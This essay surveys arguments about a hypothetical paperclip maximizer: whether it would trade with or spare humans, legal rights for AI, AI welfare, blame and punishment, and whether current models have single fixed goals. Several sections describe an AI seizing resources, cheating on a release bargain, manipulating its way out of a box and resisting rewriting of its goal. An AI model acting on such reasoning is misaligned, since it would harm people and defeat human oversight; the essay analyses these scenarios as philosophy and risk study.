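When both dare, the agreement replaces the certain crash with a lottery between crashing and swerving. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so each player's reasons for daring or swerving stay the same. If they play the new game as they would have played the old one, neither can end up worse off, whatever each expected the other to do. If both still dare, each loses an average of 2 instead of 9.

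## Would it trade with the weak, or spare them?

A paperclip maximizer has a reason to bargain with anyone who could inflict serious losses in a fight. Humans might one day be too weak to do that, but two common intuitions suggest they would still be safe. One is that trade benefits even a much stronger party, so the machine would trade with people rather than destroy them. The other is that someone who owns almost everything can spare a little, as a rich landowner might let villagers pick blackberries.

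### Comparative advantage and its limit

The intuition about trade rests on a sound economic principle, comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a paperclip maximizer can make 100 boxes of paperclips or repair 10 machines, while a team of human engineers can make 1 box or repair 2 machines. The maximizer is better at both jobs, but the engineers have a comparative advantage in repairs, because they give up only half a box for each repair while the maximizer gives up 10. The maximizer therefore gains by trading the engineers anything that takes it less time to make than 10 boxes. If it gives them medicine that takes as long to make as 4 boxes in exchange for each repair, it gains 6 boxes per repair, and the engineers get medicine they could not have made.

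This principle applies to the choice between trading and leaving each other alone, not the choice between trading and taking. Suppose that trade with humans brings the maximizer 5 units a year, but it could get 8 units a year from the land, water and sunlight that humans live on. Trading is better for it than ignoring them, but taking those resources is better still. If the takeover used up 40 units, the extra 3 units a year would make up for that in under 14 years.

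In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once people had cars, because a horse's work was not always worth its hay. Nor did it lead Europeans to leave Native Americans their land, since the land could be worth more to the Europeans than trade with its inhabitants. The weaker party also needs to be the cheapest supplier, so the engineers can't charge 4 boxes per repair if the maximizer can build a robot that does the job for 1.

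### Could legal rights make peace pay?

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are more hopeful about trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that giving AI systems some legal rights could make peace the better choice for both sides. Their argument is based on human safety and does not depend on whether humans owe such systems anything.

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has a reason to switch it off. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and it can expect governments to take the owner's side. They model this as a game in which each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

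| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AI, nothing for humans |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | nothing for the AI, 5,000 for humans | 3,000 each |

The analysis makes four assumptions about the payoffs. A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used, but attacking destroys some. Striking is better than being struck. Two simultaneous attacks destroy more than one. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack.

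Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Humans could keep the AI working for them and treat it well enough that obeying was worth 1,500 to it, which would leave them 3,500 of the 5,000 that an unopposed attack is worth. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. If an unopposed attack were worth only 3,999, no split would satisfy both. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that reduces their own payoff.

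Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract between humans and AIs not to wipe each other out would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing power in return for a vaccine, and both sides would gain from each one. If every exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges would give each side 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

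Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later gains less weight. They say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but more exchanges aren't always enough. If each exchange is worth 3 before discounting and counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000.

Their model has a more serious problem when the AI is a paperclip maximizer. The model counts the gains from conquest only once, but counts the gains from trade for as long as trade continues. A maximizer that seized resources worth 8 units a year would keep receiving those units every year. Contracts would keep it peaceful only if trade brought in more per year than conquest, or if an attack would use up too many resources or be too likely to fail.

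Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would stop protecting people if human work lost its value to the AI, and they discuss when this might happen. Their example is an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of computer chips or energy than of time. If chips are scarce, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live. If energy is scarce, people use energy it needs, and its best plan is to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

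One suggestion is that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. That would help people only if the next shortage was of something they could do without. A paperclip maximizer can use almost any matter or energy, so its needs would probably conflict with people's eventually.

The answer depends mostly on relative power. Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make a difference only for AIs of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but would run real risks in a war. Humans can manage a weaker AI without giving it rights. If the first candidates for rights could win easily and had nothing to gain from trade, they write, "we are dead either way". Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to be true, since it would need to win quickly and with few losses, before humans could destroy the resources it wanted.

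An AI with property rights could spend its earnings on becoming that powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid it to improve itself without human oversight. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if the AI attacked, which would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people.

Even when trade is the best outcome for both sides, each will attack if it is sure enough that the other is about to. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better only when the other side is less than 50% likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, this limit rises to about 83%. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would reassure the AI about human intentions.

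They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. In one experiment, researchers gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, which made them more likely to vote for peace. This may be partly because their feelings about the other side changed, which could not happen with a paperclip maximizer because it has no feelings.

### Does decision theory require it to share?

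An agent that follows functional decision theory cooperates with its exact copy. Soares, who helped to develop the theory, argued in 2022 that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would cooperate only when doing so yields more paperclips, and that people misunderstand the theory when they conclude that the maximizer would leave humanity a few stars. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the maximizer would defect, because the rock's move does not depend on the maximizer's. People who build a maximizer by accident are in the rock's position, because they have already made their move and nothing the machine does later can change it.

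Soares also considers people who still have something to offer because they have locked the maximizer in a box. They want to release it only if it will later give them half of the universe it can reach. Suppose the probability that they release it is *a* if it intends to keep the deal and *b* if it intends to cheat. An honest machine can then expect *a*/2 of that universe, and a cheating one can expect *b*, so honesty yields more paperclips only if *a* is more than twice *b*. If people release any machine whose code looks promising, without really understanding it, *a* and *b* will be nearly equal and cheating will yield more paperclips.

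Honesty is easier to sustain when people ask for less. If they asked for a tenth of the universe, *a* would need to be only 11% higher than *b*. But Soares doubts that they would get even one star, which he estimates is about 10⁻²⁴ of the total. After its release, the machine could study how people had made their decision and become almost certain that its intentions had not affected it.

He adds that anyone who could read an alien mind this accurately could probably build a machine that wanted to help in the first place. He also expects a real superintelligence to manipulate its way out of the box before any bargaining begins, but his argument about honesty does not depend on this claim about its abilities.

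### Sunlight and seventy-seven dollars

If trade and decision theory offer so little protection, people might still hope that a superintelligence would be generous. Even if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than half a billionth of the sunlight. In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and that Arnault will not give you $77 just because he is rich. Yudkowsky is arguing that a powerful agent will not give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it doesn't have, not that Arnault has never done any good.

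When a rich person spares something, satiation and concern for others usually both play a part. Suppose the Sun's full output would make 10³⁰ paperclips. A paperclip maximizer that left the gap would make about 4.5 × 10²⁰ fewer. An agent whose utility was the square root of the number of paperclips would lose only about 230,000 out of 10¹⁵. Satiation makes the loss far smaller, but an agent with no concern for others gets nothing in return for accepting it, so it would take the sunlight too.

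Commenters on LessWrong raised several objections to the essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence). One pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Another replied that Arnault chose the causes himself, and that a machine would have no particular reason to choose humans. A paperclip maximizer would choose only paperclips.

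Another objection is that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, not to receive a gift. One reader compares humanity to a founder whose company made $77 a year before Arnault took it over and turned it into a giant. If the founder asked for $77 a year to avoid starving, Arnault would probably agree, but out of sympathy or a sense of fairness. To a paperclip maximizer, sunlight that people have always had is worth the same number of paperclips as any other sunlight.

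The maximizer might spare Earth if someone else rewarded it for doing so. One reader suggests that it might suspect it was in a simulation designed to test whether it would spare its creators. If passing the test would earn it as many paperclips as the whole Sun could provide, a one-in-two-billion chance of that reward would justify leaving the gap. But Soares sees no reason to expect simulators to reward kindness rather than, say, filling the universe with corkscrews. The machine would also have to consider simulators who rewarded it for taking everything, and the two possibilities might cancel out.

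### A very small concern for humans

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a real AI would care nothing for humans. He argues that people care slightly about what weaker creatures want, and would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on satisfying those wants. Humans are the only example of intelligent minds, so he thinks it strange to be confident that an AI would care a million times less. If an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on what existing weak agents want, people might survive. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

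Whether a trillionth is enough depends partly on what resources the machine can use. If the Sun were its only resource, leaving Earth its light would take about 450 times that share. If it could also use the rest of the reachable universe, a trillionth would be far more than enough to cover that sunlight. One LessWrong reader notes that the machine would also have to keep its solar collectors' heat away from Earth. Another points out that a delay in gathering energy could put some distant stars permanently out of reach.

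The kind of concern matters as well as its size. Soares argues that most ways of caring about what people want would not turn out well for them. For example, a machine that simply granted wishes might leave only the most careful people alive and well. Christiano replies that someone who wanted to help a creature would try something else if they saw that it hated the proposed help. A reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* asks why a machine with a trace of kindness would not also have a trace of cruelty, such as enjoying power over others. Christiano had set that possibility aside because he was disputing only the claim that an indifferent AI would use people for their atoms.

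None of this affects a pure paperclip maximizer, which by definition has no concern for humans. But a machine with a second, minor goal could behave differently. In the earlier example, taking brought in 8 units a year and trading brought in 5. If the machine also valued human survival at 4 units a year, peaceful trade would be worth 9, so it would trade instead of taking.

A large enough gain would outweigh this second value, as with the agent that would rob a bank for two million paperclips. This would happen, for instance, if the machine found a way to get 20 units a year from the same land. Christiano has in mind a share of the machine's resources, which would grow as those resources grew. A goal of having as many happy people as possible might not protect anyone now alive either, if new people took fewer resources to keep happy.

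### A goal that can be satisfied

An agent that needs only a million paperclips has much less reason to take Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for such an agent, since a more ambitious one could solve harder problems and earn them more money. He compares a capable AI to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. One LessWrong reader offers a counterexample in HexHex, a program for the board game Hex. Its developers trained it only to maximise its chance of winning, and it was often slow to finish the game once it was sure to win.

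A goal with a limit makes trade more attractive. Suppose an agent cares only about the chance that a million paperclips will exist. People offer to make them, and the agent thinks they are 99.9% likely to keep their word. If seizing the factories would succeed 95% of the time, it accepts the offer. A limit also makes the bargain over the box easier to reach. Half the universe would be more than enough for this agent, so it would lose almost nothing by giving up the other half, and *a* would need to be only slightly higher than *b*.

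*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers real systems with modest aims of this kind. If an AI wanted a high score from whoever graded its work, for example, developers could give it one. But Redwood Research warns that there would still be a high risk of such AIs taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

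For example, if the agent that wants a million paperclips became so powerful that seizing the factories would succeed 99.99% of the time, force would be more reliable than the humans' promise. With no concern for the people involved, it would break off the deal to raise its chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

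## Do we owe it anything, and can it be blamed?

People who expect no mercy from a paperclip maximizer still have to decide how to treat it. We think wrecking a person's life's work does them serious harm, and we would resent and blame a person who killed thousands of people for steel. Both reactions formed among beings who can suffer and care about one another. A paperclip maximizer can do neither, so it is unclear whether anyone can wrong it or whether it can do wrong.

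### Does blocking its goal harm it?

Harming an agent means making its life go worse for it, so whether we can harm an artificial agent depends on what makes a life go well. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the three main theories of wellbeing to AI agents built around language models. We can use the same theories to ask whether a paperclip maximizer is harmed when its owner closes a factory that would have made a billion paperclips.

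According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain. The maximizer feels neither, so closing the factory does it no harm.

According to desire satisfactionism, a life goes well to the extent that the agent gets what it wants. Many philosophers came to prefer this theory because of a thought experiment about a machine that gives people any pleasant experience they choose, while their desires about the real world go unfulfilled. Many people think life in the machine would be worse than ordinary life. The maximizer would also refuse to enter it, because it wants real paperclips, not simulated ones. On this theory, closing the factory could harm the maximizer a great deal, because it has no other desires to satisfy, whereas a person who loses a job may still have friends and music.

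Some versions of the theory exclude certain desires. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees. Acting on the urge does not seem to benefit him, and Chris Heathwood concludes that only things that genuinely attract us contribute to our wellbeing. If attraction has to be felt, nothing attracts the maximizer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest instead that a compulsion bypasses an agent's reasoning about how to achieve its goals, while genuine attraction works through that reasoning. By this test, paperclips attract the maximizer as strongly as anything could, because all its planning is about them.

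Shulman and Bostrom (2020) mention in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some philosophers apply a stricter exclusion and disregard unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. These philosophers would probably disregard a desire for endless paperclips too.

The remaining theory is that some things make a life go better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include knowledge, achievement and friendship. The maximizer would have knowledge, including more metallurgy than anyone alive, but no friendships. Its achievements are harder to assess. Shulman and Bostrom describe an account on which the best achievements meet difficult goals through plans with many layers of sub-plans. A solar system full of paperclip factories would rate very highly on that account, but someone who thinks an achievement must also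 be worthwhile would not count them as an achievement. The theory also has the odd implication that giving the maximizer a library might do it more good than reopening its factory, even though it would trade the library for a single paperclip.

### Can something without feelings be worse off?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think we could harm something that feels nothing, an idea many people find absurd. They ask us to imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and to suppose that satisfying its desires does it no good. If we then gave it one constant experience, a blank white visual field, it would be conscious, but it would be strange if this made satisfying its desires good for it. They think that adding a constant mild pleasure would make no difference either.

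They also consider someone whose desires come true during a dreamless sleep. It seems natural to say that this person's life improved overnight. A defender of the consciousness requirement can answer that the sleeper still has the capacity for experience, which is what matters. But a being might have that capacity and never use it, so the amended requirement would allow a life to go well or badly without any experiences.

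The white field example is not decisive. A defender can say that wellbeing requires feelings that respond to how one's life is going, and neither the whiteness nor the constant pleasure does this. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* (2026), Veit replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, should remain a requirement. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* argues that the leading versions of all three theories do not imply that existing systems have wellbeing. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, most of whom doubted that a computer system could have welfare without subjective experience. Their doubt is more striking because the sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously.

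If desires without feelings are enough for welfare, companies and fictional characters might seem to have welfare too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini avoid this conclusion by comparing companies and characters to a marionette, whose movements we explain by the puppeteer's beliefs about those movements. Microsoft sues Google only because a lawyer files the papers, believing that Microsoft is suing. Nobody controls a paperclip maximizer in this way. If an agent can have welfare just by having desires of its own, the maximizer is a clear example.

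An agent might also have moral standing for reasons other than welfare. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI that feels nothing could in principle be a person. They use John Rawls's later work, in which a person is anyone who can have a sense of justice and can form a conception of the good. Neither capacity, they argue, requires sentience. The paperclip maximizer would not qualify. For Rawls, having a sense of justice includes being able to act from fair terms of cooperation, and the maximizer would follow such terms only when doing so produced more paperclips. The capacity for a conception of the good includes being able to revise that conception, but the maximizer's goal is fixed.

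Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think we may never settle these questions, and they recommend caution. Suppose pressing a button would win you $10 but torture the person in a video, and you think there is a 90% chance the "person" is a robotic dummy. Pressing it would still be wrong. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't melt down a maximizer's paperclips for fun. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object only to lowering an AI's wellbeing without an offsetting benefit, and keeping people alive is a very large benefit.

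### What to get Clippy for Christmas

Even if the maximizer's desires matter, it is not obvious how much weight we should give them. *In search of benevolence* (Carlsmith, 2021) explores a problem for anyone who wants to help others, using the example of what to get a paperclip maximizer, nicknamed Clippy, for Christmas.

An altruist can give people what seems good for them or what they want. If Little Billy wants an Xbox and his grandmother gives him a wildflower guide, she imposes her will on him a little. The gap between the two is much wider for Clippy. A holiday or a week of bliss would be useless to her unless she could use it to get more paperclips made. More paperclips are the only present she wants, and it would serve her goal just as well if you made them in another galaxy and never told her. Creating her would not necessarily be a favour. If the materials used to build her could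 have become more paperclips than she could ever make, she would prefer that we had made the paperclips instead.

Carlsmith would add a tennis ball to a distant box for a man who longs for the number of balls in it to be even, and he would make a few paperclips for a Clippy who lay awake at night hoping for them. He feels less sympathy when he imagines Clippy as an unconscious factory running sophisticated software, but he worries that this difference is arbitrary. If preferences are what matter, it is unclear why they should have to be accompanied by feelings. Yet if we attribute preferences to anything whose behaviour we can usefully describe that way, we may owe something to thermostats and forest fires.

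Giving everyone's preferences equal weight has worse problems. Carlsmith imagines distant star systems with so many paperclip maximizers that building paperclip factories would satisfy more preferences than saving human lives. The maximizers would never find out what we did, and Carlsmith would not build the factories. He also imagines a vast number of sadists who all want someone to suffer in a patch of desert they will never see. With enough sadists, their combined preferences outweigh the victim's. We could ignore sadistic preferences, but then we would be judging other people's preferences by our own values, which this approach was supposed to avoid.

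Carlsmith concludes that altruists must accept imposing their own values on others to some extent. He compares them to Johnny Appleseed, the American famous for planting apple trees, who offers them even to people who would prefer cherries. Altruists can still do a lot to help others in the ways those others want, but they don't have to turn the world into office supplies just because enough agents want them to.

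### One goal in many copies

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than everyone else loses. If we should maximise total welfare, we should apparently sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could become such beings by copying themselves quickly, living on fewer resources, thinking thousands of times faster than people, or having extremely strong desires.

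Strength of desire is the hardest of these to establish. Utilities can't be compared between agents, so we can't infer from a maximizer's choices that it wants a paperclip more than a child wants to live. Rating every agent's outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) would keep any agent from counting for more because it wants things more intensely, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that such methods may give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind.

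Rating outcomes this way doesn't solve the problem of insatiable or easily copied agents. Suppose humanity is a single agent whose satisfaction is the square root of its share of all resources, while each copy of a paperclip maximizer has satisfaction equal to the share that goes to paperclips, whichever copy makes them. The table shows the division of resources that maximizes total satisfaction when each copy counts as much as humanity.

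| Copies of the maximizer | Humanity's share | Humanity's satisfaction | Each copy's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

Even a single maximizer gets three quarters of everything, because humanity gains less from each additional unit while the maximizer's gains don't shrink. Fifty copies of the maximizer together get nearly everything.

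Elections have a similar problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that if every AI instance had one vote, the digital beings that copied themselves fastest would get most of the political power. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. We would probably want the same rule for humans if they could duplicate themselves.

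What we owe a paperclip maximizer depends partly on whether its copies have separate interests. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, treat each copy of an artificial self as a separate candidate for welfare, but say that copies with the same contents have the same interests. There is a good case for counting a paperclip maximizer's interest only once, because a single new paperclip gives two maximizers what they want, whereas two hungry people need two meals.

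Shulman and Bostrom also consider a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. They think the digital economy could be so rich that humans might still get more than 90% of the benefit of having everything. This requires the benefit of extra resources to level off much sooner than the square root in the table does. The compromise is attractive if the digital minds would be happy. If they are paperclip maximizers, it means turning almost everything into paperclips, which is hard to justify unless their desires matter a great deal.

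### The people who like paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith separates two fears about the maximizer. One is that it will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that its values will shape the future instead of ours. To consider the second fear on its own, he imagines a liberal society that includes a sect of humans who like paperclips.

The members of this sect are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they spend most of their money on paperclips. Their neighbours listen to noise music, watch bad television or collect stamps. By ordinary liberal standards, all of these people should be free to enjoy their hobbies as long as they don't harm anyone. Carlsmith calls a wish to interfere with them a "meddling preference", because it concerns what other people do with what is properly theirs.

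He then makes the sect more powerful. Its members are unusually productive and well organised, and they grow rich through honest trade that benefits everyone. Eventually they will control most of the future's resources and use them for paperclips. They will still respect everyone else's rights, and the rest of humanity will have ample resources for its own projects. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, because he would much rather the galaxies contained joy and love. But he compares it to losing a race to settle uninhabited land, which does not justify violence the way an invasion does.

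Toleration has limits, even on private property. Nobody may torture a child at home, and Carlsmith says the same about digital minds that can suffer. But making paperclips does not hurt anyone. Carlsmith thinks a visitor who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers, with no suffering and little happiness, should mostly leave them alone, even if the visitor could take over.

Being "nicer than Clippy" also means giving some weight to what others want and helping them when this requires little sacrifice. Carlsmith is open to treating agents this way even if they are not sentient, partly because he doubts that our concept of consciousness is clear enough for us to decide who matters. For example, aliens might inspect our minds, fail to find the exact structure they care about, and conclude that we don't matter.

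Carlsmith's example of a sect devoted to paperclips shows why horror at a paperclip maximizer is a poor guide to what is wrong with it. The sect's members also prize paperclips, but they are good neighbours. Someone who murdered the family next door to pay for a children's hospital would be a far worse neighbour than they are, despite having a much better aim.

### Should we tolerate the maximizer too?

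Carlsmith stresses that he is not predicting that misaligned AIs will behave like the sect. The sect's members respect other people's property because they are decent, whereas a maximizer would do so only when stealing would leave it with fewer paperclips. As long as the police were stronger than the maximizer, an observer might not be able to tell it from a member of the sect.

Obeying the law for selfish reasons is not a crime. A liberal state leaves alone people who refrain from shoplifting only because of the cameras. So Carlsmith's first conclusion applies to the maximizer. As long as the maximizer obeys the law, neither its goal of making paperclips nor its lack of respect for the law is a reason to punish it.

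Carlsmith's conclusion about the powerful sect does not apply to a paperclip maximizer. He had to assume that the sect's members would stay honest once nobody could stop them, and a maximizer would not. Every honest sale brings it closer to being able to take the rest by force, so a limit on how much it could own might be fair, although the same limit would be unjust to the sect. Similarly, Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* that a free society should restrict intolerant religious groups only when it has good reason to believe that its own security is in danger. A weak maximizer under close supervision might not give it such a reason, but one building its own army would.

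The sect also has stronger claims on us. Its members have families and feelings, and they would be miserable if we emptied their warehouses. The maximizer's claim depends on whether unfelt desires matter. Granting the maximizer legal rights might still help keep the peace, but we would be doing that for human safety.

### Is a utilitarian any better?

Carlsmith observes that the paperclip maximizer looks a lot like a total utilitarian, who wants the sum of all happiness to be as large as possible. In theory, a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would also kill everyone and use their atoms to make "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible.

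Suppose the resources that support one person with a happiness of 10 could instead run 1,000 tiny digital minds with a happiness of 1 each. The utilitarian would replace the person, because total happiness would rise from 10 to 1,000. If machines can't feel anything, the utilitarian would keep the person, but the maximizer would still use the person's resources for paperclips. The utilitarian's aim also involves someone who benefits. Carlsmith says the most attractive forms of hedonistic utilitarianism remind us that somebody experiences the pleasure.

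According to Carlsmith, both agents lack respect for boundaries. They care about what the whole world contains, so whose body or house they have to use makes no basic difference to them. Adding a rule against killing may not help if the rule gives way when enough is at stake, and a universe full of hedonium could easily be enough.

In his preceding essay, Carlsmith asks whether humans might be paperclippers to one another. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each regard the other's ideal universe as almost worthless. Carlsmith thinks many humans would create something much better than paperclips, and he warns against judging people mainly by what they would do with all the galaxies. This is sensible, because the two utilitarians could live peacefully next door to each other for years if neither had the power to seize the other's house.

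### Resentment and psychopaths

Suppose a paperclip maximizer kills everyone in a town to get the steel in their cars. The victims' relatives would probably resent it, as they would a human killer. *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 lecture by the philosopher P. F. Strawson, gives the classic account of resentment as a response to the ill will or indifference that an action shows. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you resent only the contempt.

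People give up resentment for two main reasons. They may learn that the action did not show ill will or indifference, because the person slipped or was pushed. Or they may decide that they can't have an ordinary relationship with the person, as with a very young child or someone with a severe mental illness. In the second case, Strawson says, we take an "objective attitude" and see the person as someone to manage, treat or guard against.

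The maximizer knew that the people would die and went ahead anyway. It bore them no malice, but according to Strawson we also resent indifference. The relatives therefore have to decide whether the maximizer is the kind of agent it makes sense to resent.

Psychopaths are the closest human comparison. They show little guilt or empathy, though many can recite moral rules. Researchers disagree about how well psychopaths understand these rules. James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopathic offenders were bad at distinguishing moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told prisoners how many acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to pick these out. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

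If psychopaths don't understand morality, that might partly excuse them, as it excuses young children. The maximizer would not have this excuse, because it could be an expert on ethics. It is therefore a simpler test than the psychopath of whether an agent that understands morality but doesn't care about it can be blamed.

If the maximizer is a hazard, resenting it is like resenting a flood. The case for treating it this way draws on the philosopher Gary Watson's view that blame is a form of moral address. Blaming people means making a demand of them, which makes sense only if they can recognise the demand as a reason to act. If the relatives told the maximizer that it should have cared about the victims, it would learn something about how humans behave, but it would have no reason to act differently unless what it learned affected its production.

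Others would hold the maximizer responsible. Matthew Talbert argues that psychopaths can be blameworthy, even if nobody could have persuaded them to care, because their actions show that they don't treat their victims' interests as reasons. A maximizer, unlike a flood, knows that its victims will die and does not count this against its plan. On Talbert's view, it could be as blameworthy as any human killer.

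The comparison with psychopaths is imperfect, however. A psychopath who steals without remorse may be furious when someone steals from him. He treats his own interests as important and other people's as worthless, which looks like contempt. The maximizer does not think it matters more than its victims, since it would melt itself down too if that would produce more paperclips.

David Shoemaker's work on responsibility suggests a position between these two. An action can reveal what an agent is like even if the agent is not accountable to others for it. We can call the maximizer ruthless and refuse to trust it, while accepting that it is not a suitable target for resentment. This view seems the most plausible, because the maximizer's choices come from its goal but no moral demand could motivate it.

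The people who built the maximizer can be blamed in the ordinary way. Carlsmith notes that humans would be creating these machines without adequate care and for motives that are not always admirable. Caviola and Saad mention a concern that giving moral consideration to AI systems could excuse the responsible humans. It need not, just as a killer's guilt does not reduce the guilt of the person who hired him.

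### Punishment and self-defence

Even if the maximizer is only a hazard, we can lock it up, or deter it with fines as we would a company. These measures work whether or not it deserves them, but containment and deterrence give us no reason to punish it when the punishment won't affect anyone's future behaviour.

Suppose the maximizer is locked up permanently, still owns a million paperclips, and nobody outside will ever learn what happens to them. Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer might want to melt the paperclips down. To justify this, they would need to show that the maximizer is blameworthy and that the loss would harm it. The loss would be a severe punishment if wellbeing consists of satisfied desires, but if it consists of pleasure and pain, the loss wouldn't harm a maximizer that feels neither. On the second view, the maximizer could deserve punishment even though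 nothing we did would count as punishing it.

We could also reform the maximizer by replacing its goal. Forcibly rewriting a person's deepest values would be gravely wrong, even if it prevented crimes. The maximizer would resist as strongly as a person would, but only because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

Self-defence does not obviously require blame. Carlsmith says you may kill someone who breaks into your home to kill you, if this is necessary and proportionate. You may even kill five attackers if you have to, although you may not run over five pedestrians to reach a hospital in time. Nozick imagined that you are trapped at the bottom of a well and someone throws an innocent man down it. The man will crush you unless you destroy him with a ray gun. Nozick left open whether you may, but Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that you may kill an innocent threat to save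 your own life.

Jeff McMahan disagrees, arguing that people become liable to defensive killing only if they are morally responsible for a threat, so the falling man keeps his right not to be killed. If the maximizer had the same right, excusing it from blame would make it harder to justify destroying it. But the most familiar grounds for such a right are feelings and personhood, and the maximizer has neither.

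Even so, if its desires matter at all, we should choose the least harmful of the equally safe ways to stop it. With a human attacker, that usually means capturing them instead of killing them. The maximizer values its own survival only as a means to more paperclips, so storing its program and never running it again would be no kinder than deleting it. It would be kinder not to destroy the paperclips it had already made.

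## Do today's AI systems resemble the single-goal agent?

The paperclip maximizer has one fixed goal because the people who imagined it defined it that way. In 2022 the pseudonymous AI blogger nostalgebraist asked why so many writers expect advanced AI to be like this too. Arguments about dangerous AI often take four separate assumptions for granted:

- The AI has a single terminal goal.
- The goal is fixed, so the AI will never change it if left to itself.
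- The AI's outermost process serves this goal and decides which of the AI's abilities to use and when.
- An AI that is very good at many particular tasks will also have such a process, and won't just be a collection of skills.

nostalgebraist called an AI that fits this description a "wrapper-mind", because the goal wraps around everything else. People don't seem to be wrapper-minds. A surgeon may operate brilliantly and play good chess without ranking the two by what they contribute to one final end, and she may care about different things at sixty than she did at thirty.

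### Why an advanced AI might have a fixed goal

A common answer to nostalgebraist's question is that agents with inconsistent preferences lose out, but this argument gives no reason to expect a narrow goal. Suppose someone will pay 10p to swap tea for coffee, 10p to swap coffee for juice, and 10p to swap juice for tea. After three swaps they have tea again and are 30p poorer. Agents that face competition may therefore end up with consistent preferences, and so with a utility function, but that function can give weight to friendship, music and tea together.

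An AI might keep its current aims from changing, but if it had many aims it would preserve all of them, so goal preservation would not turn it into a single-goal agent.

Developers train AI systems to get high scores, and customers want systems that keep working at a task until they finish it. These pressures might produce an agent that cares only about the score, or about whatever usually led to it. But selecting for one outcome doesn't always produce an agent with one goal. Natural selection favours only the spread of genes, yet it produced people who adopt children and take vows of celibacy.

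*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and denies that evolved minds have a single utility function. Animals have many partly independent ways of telling good from bad. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry, pain makes it pull back from a thorn, and the memory of pain makes it avoid the bush. On this account, the brain never combines these evaluations into one number. That fits poorly with the experiments Muehlhauser and Helm reviewed, in which neurons encoded the expected value of each available action. But a brain could combine values for some choices and not others.

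The same argument extends to language models, which learn to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing before developers train them further to give useful answers. Asked to continue the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to produce "wrong" than "OK", because that is what people write. It therefore picks up many human values along with facts. This is a good reason to doubt that a model trained on human text would care only about paperclips. It is a weaker reason to expect the model to behave well, because people also write crime novels, and a prompt can make a murderer's words the most likely continuation.

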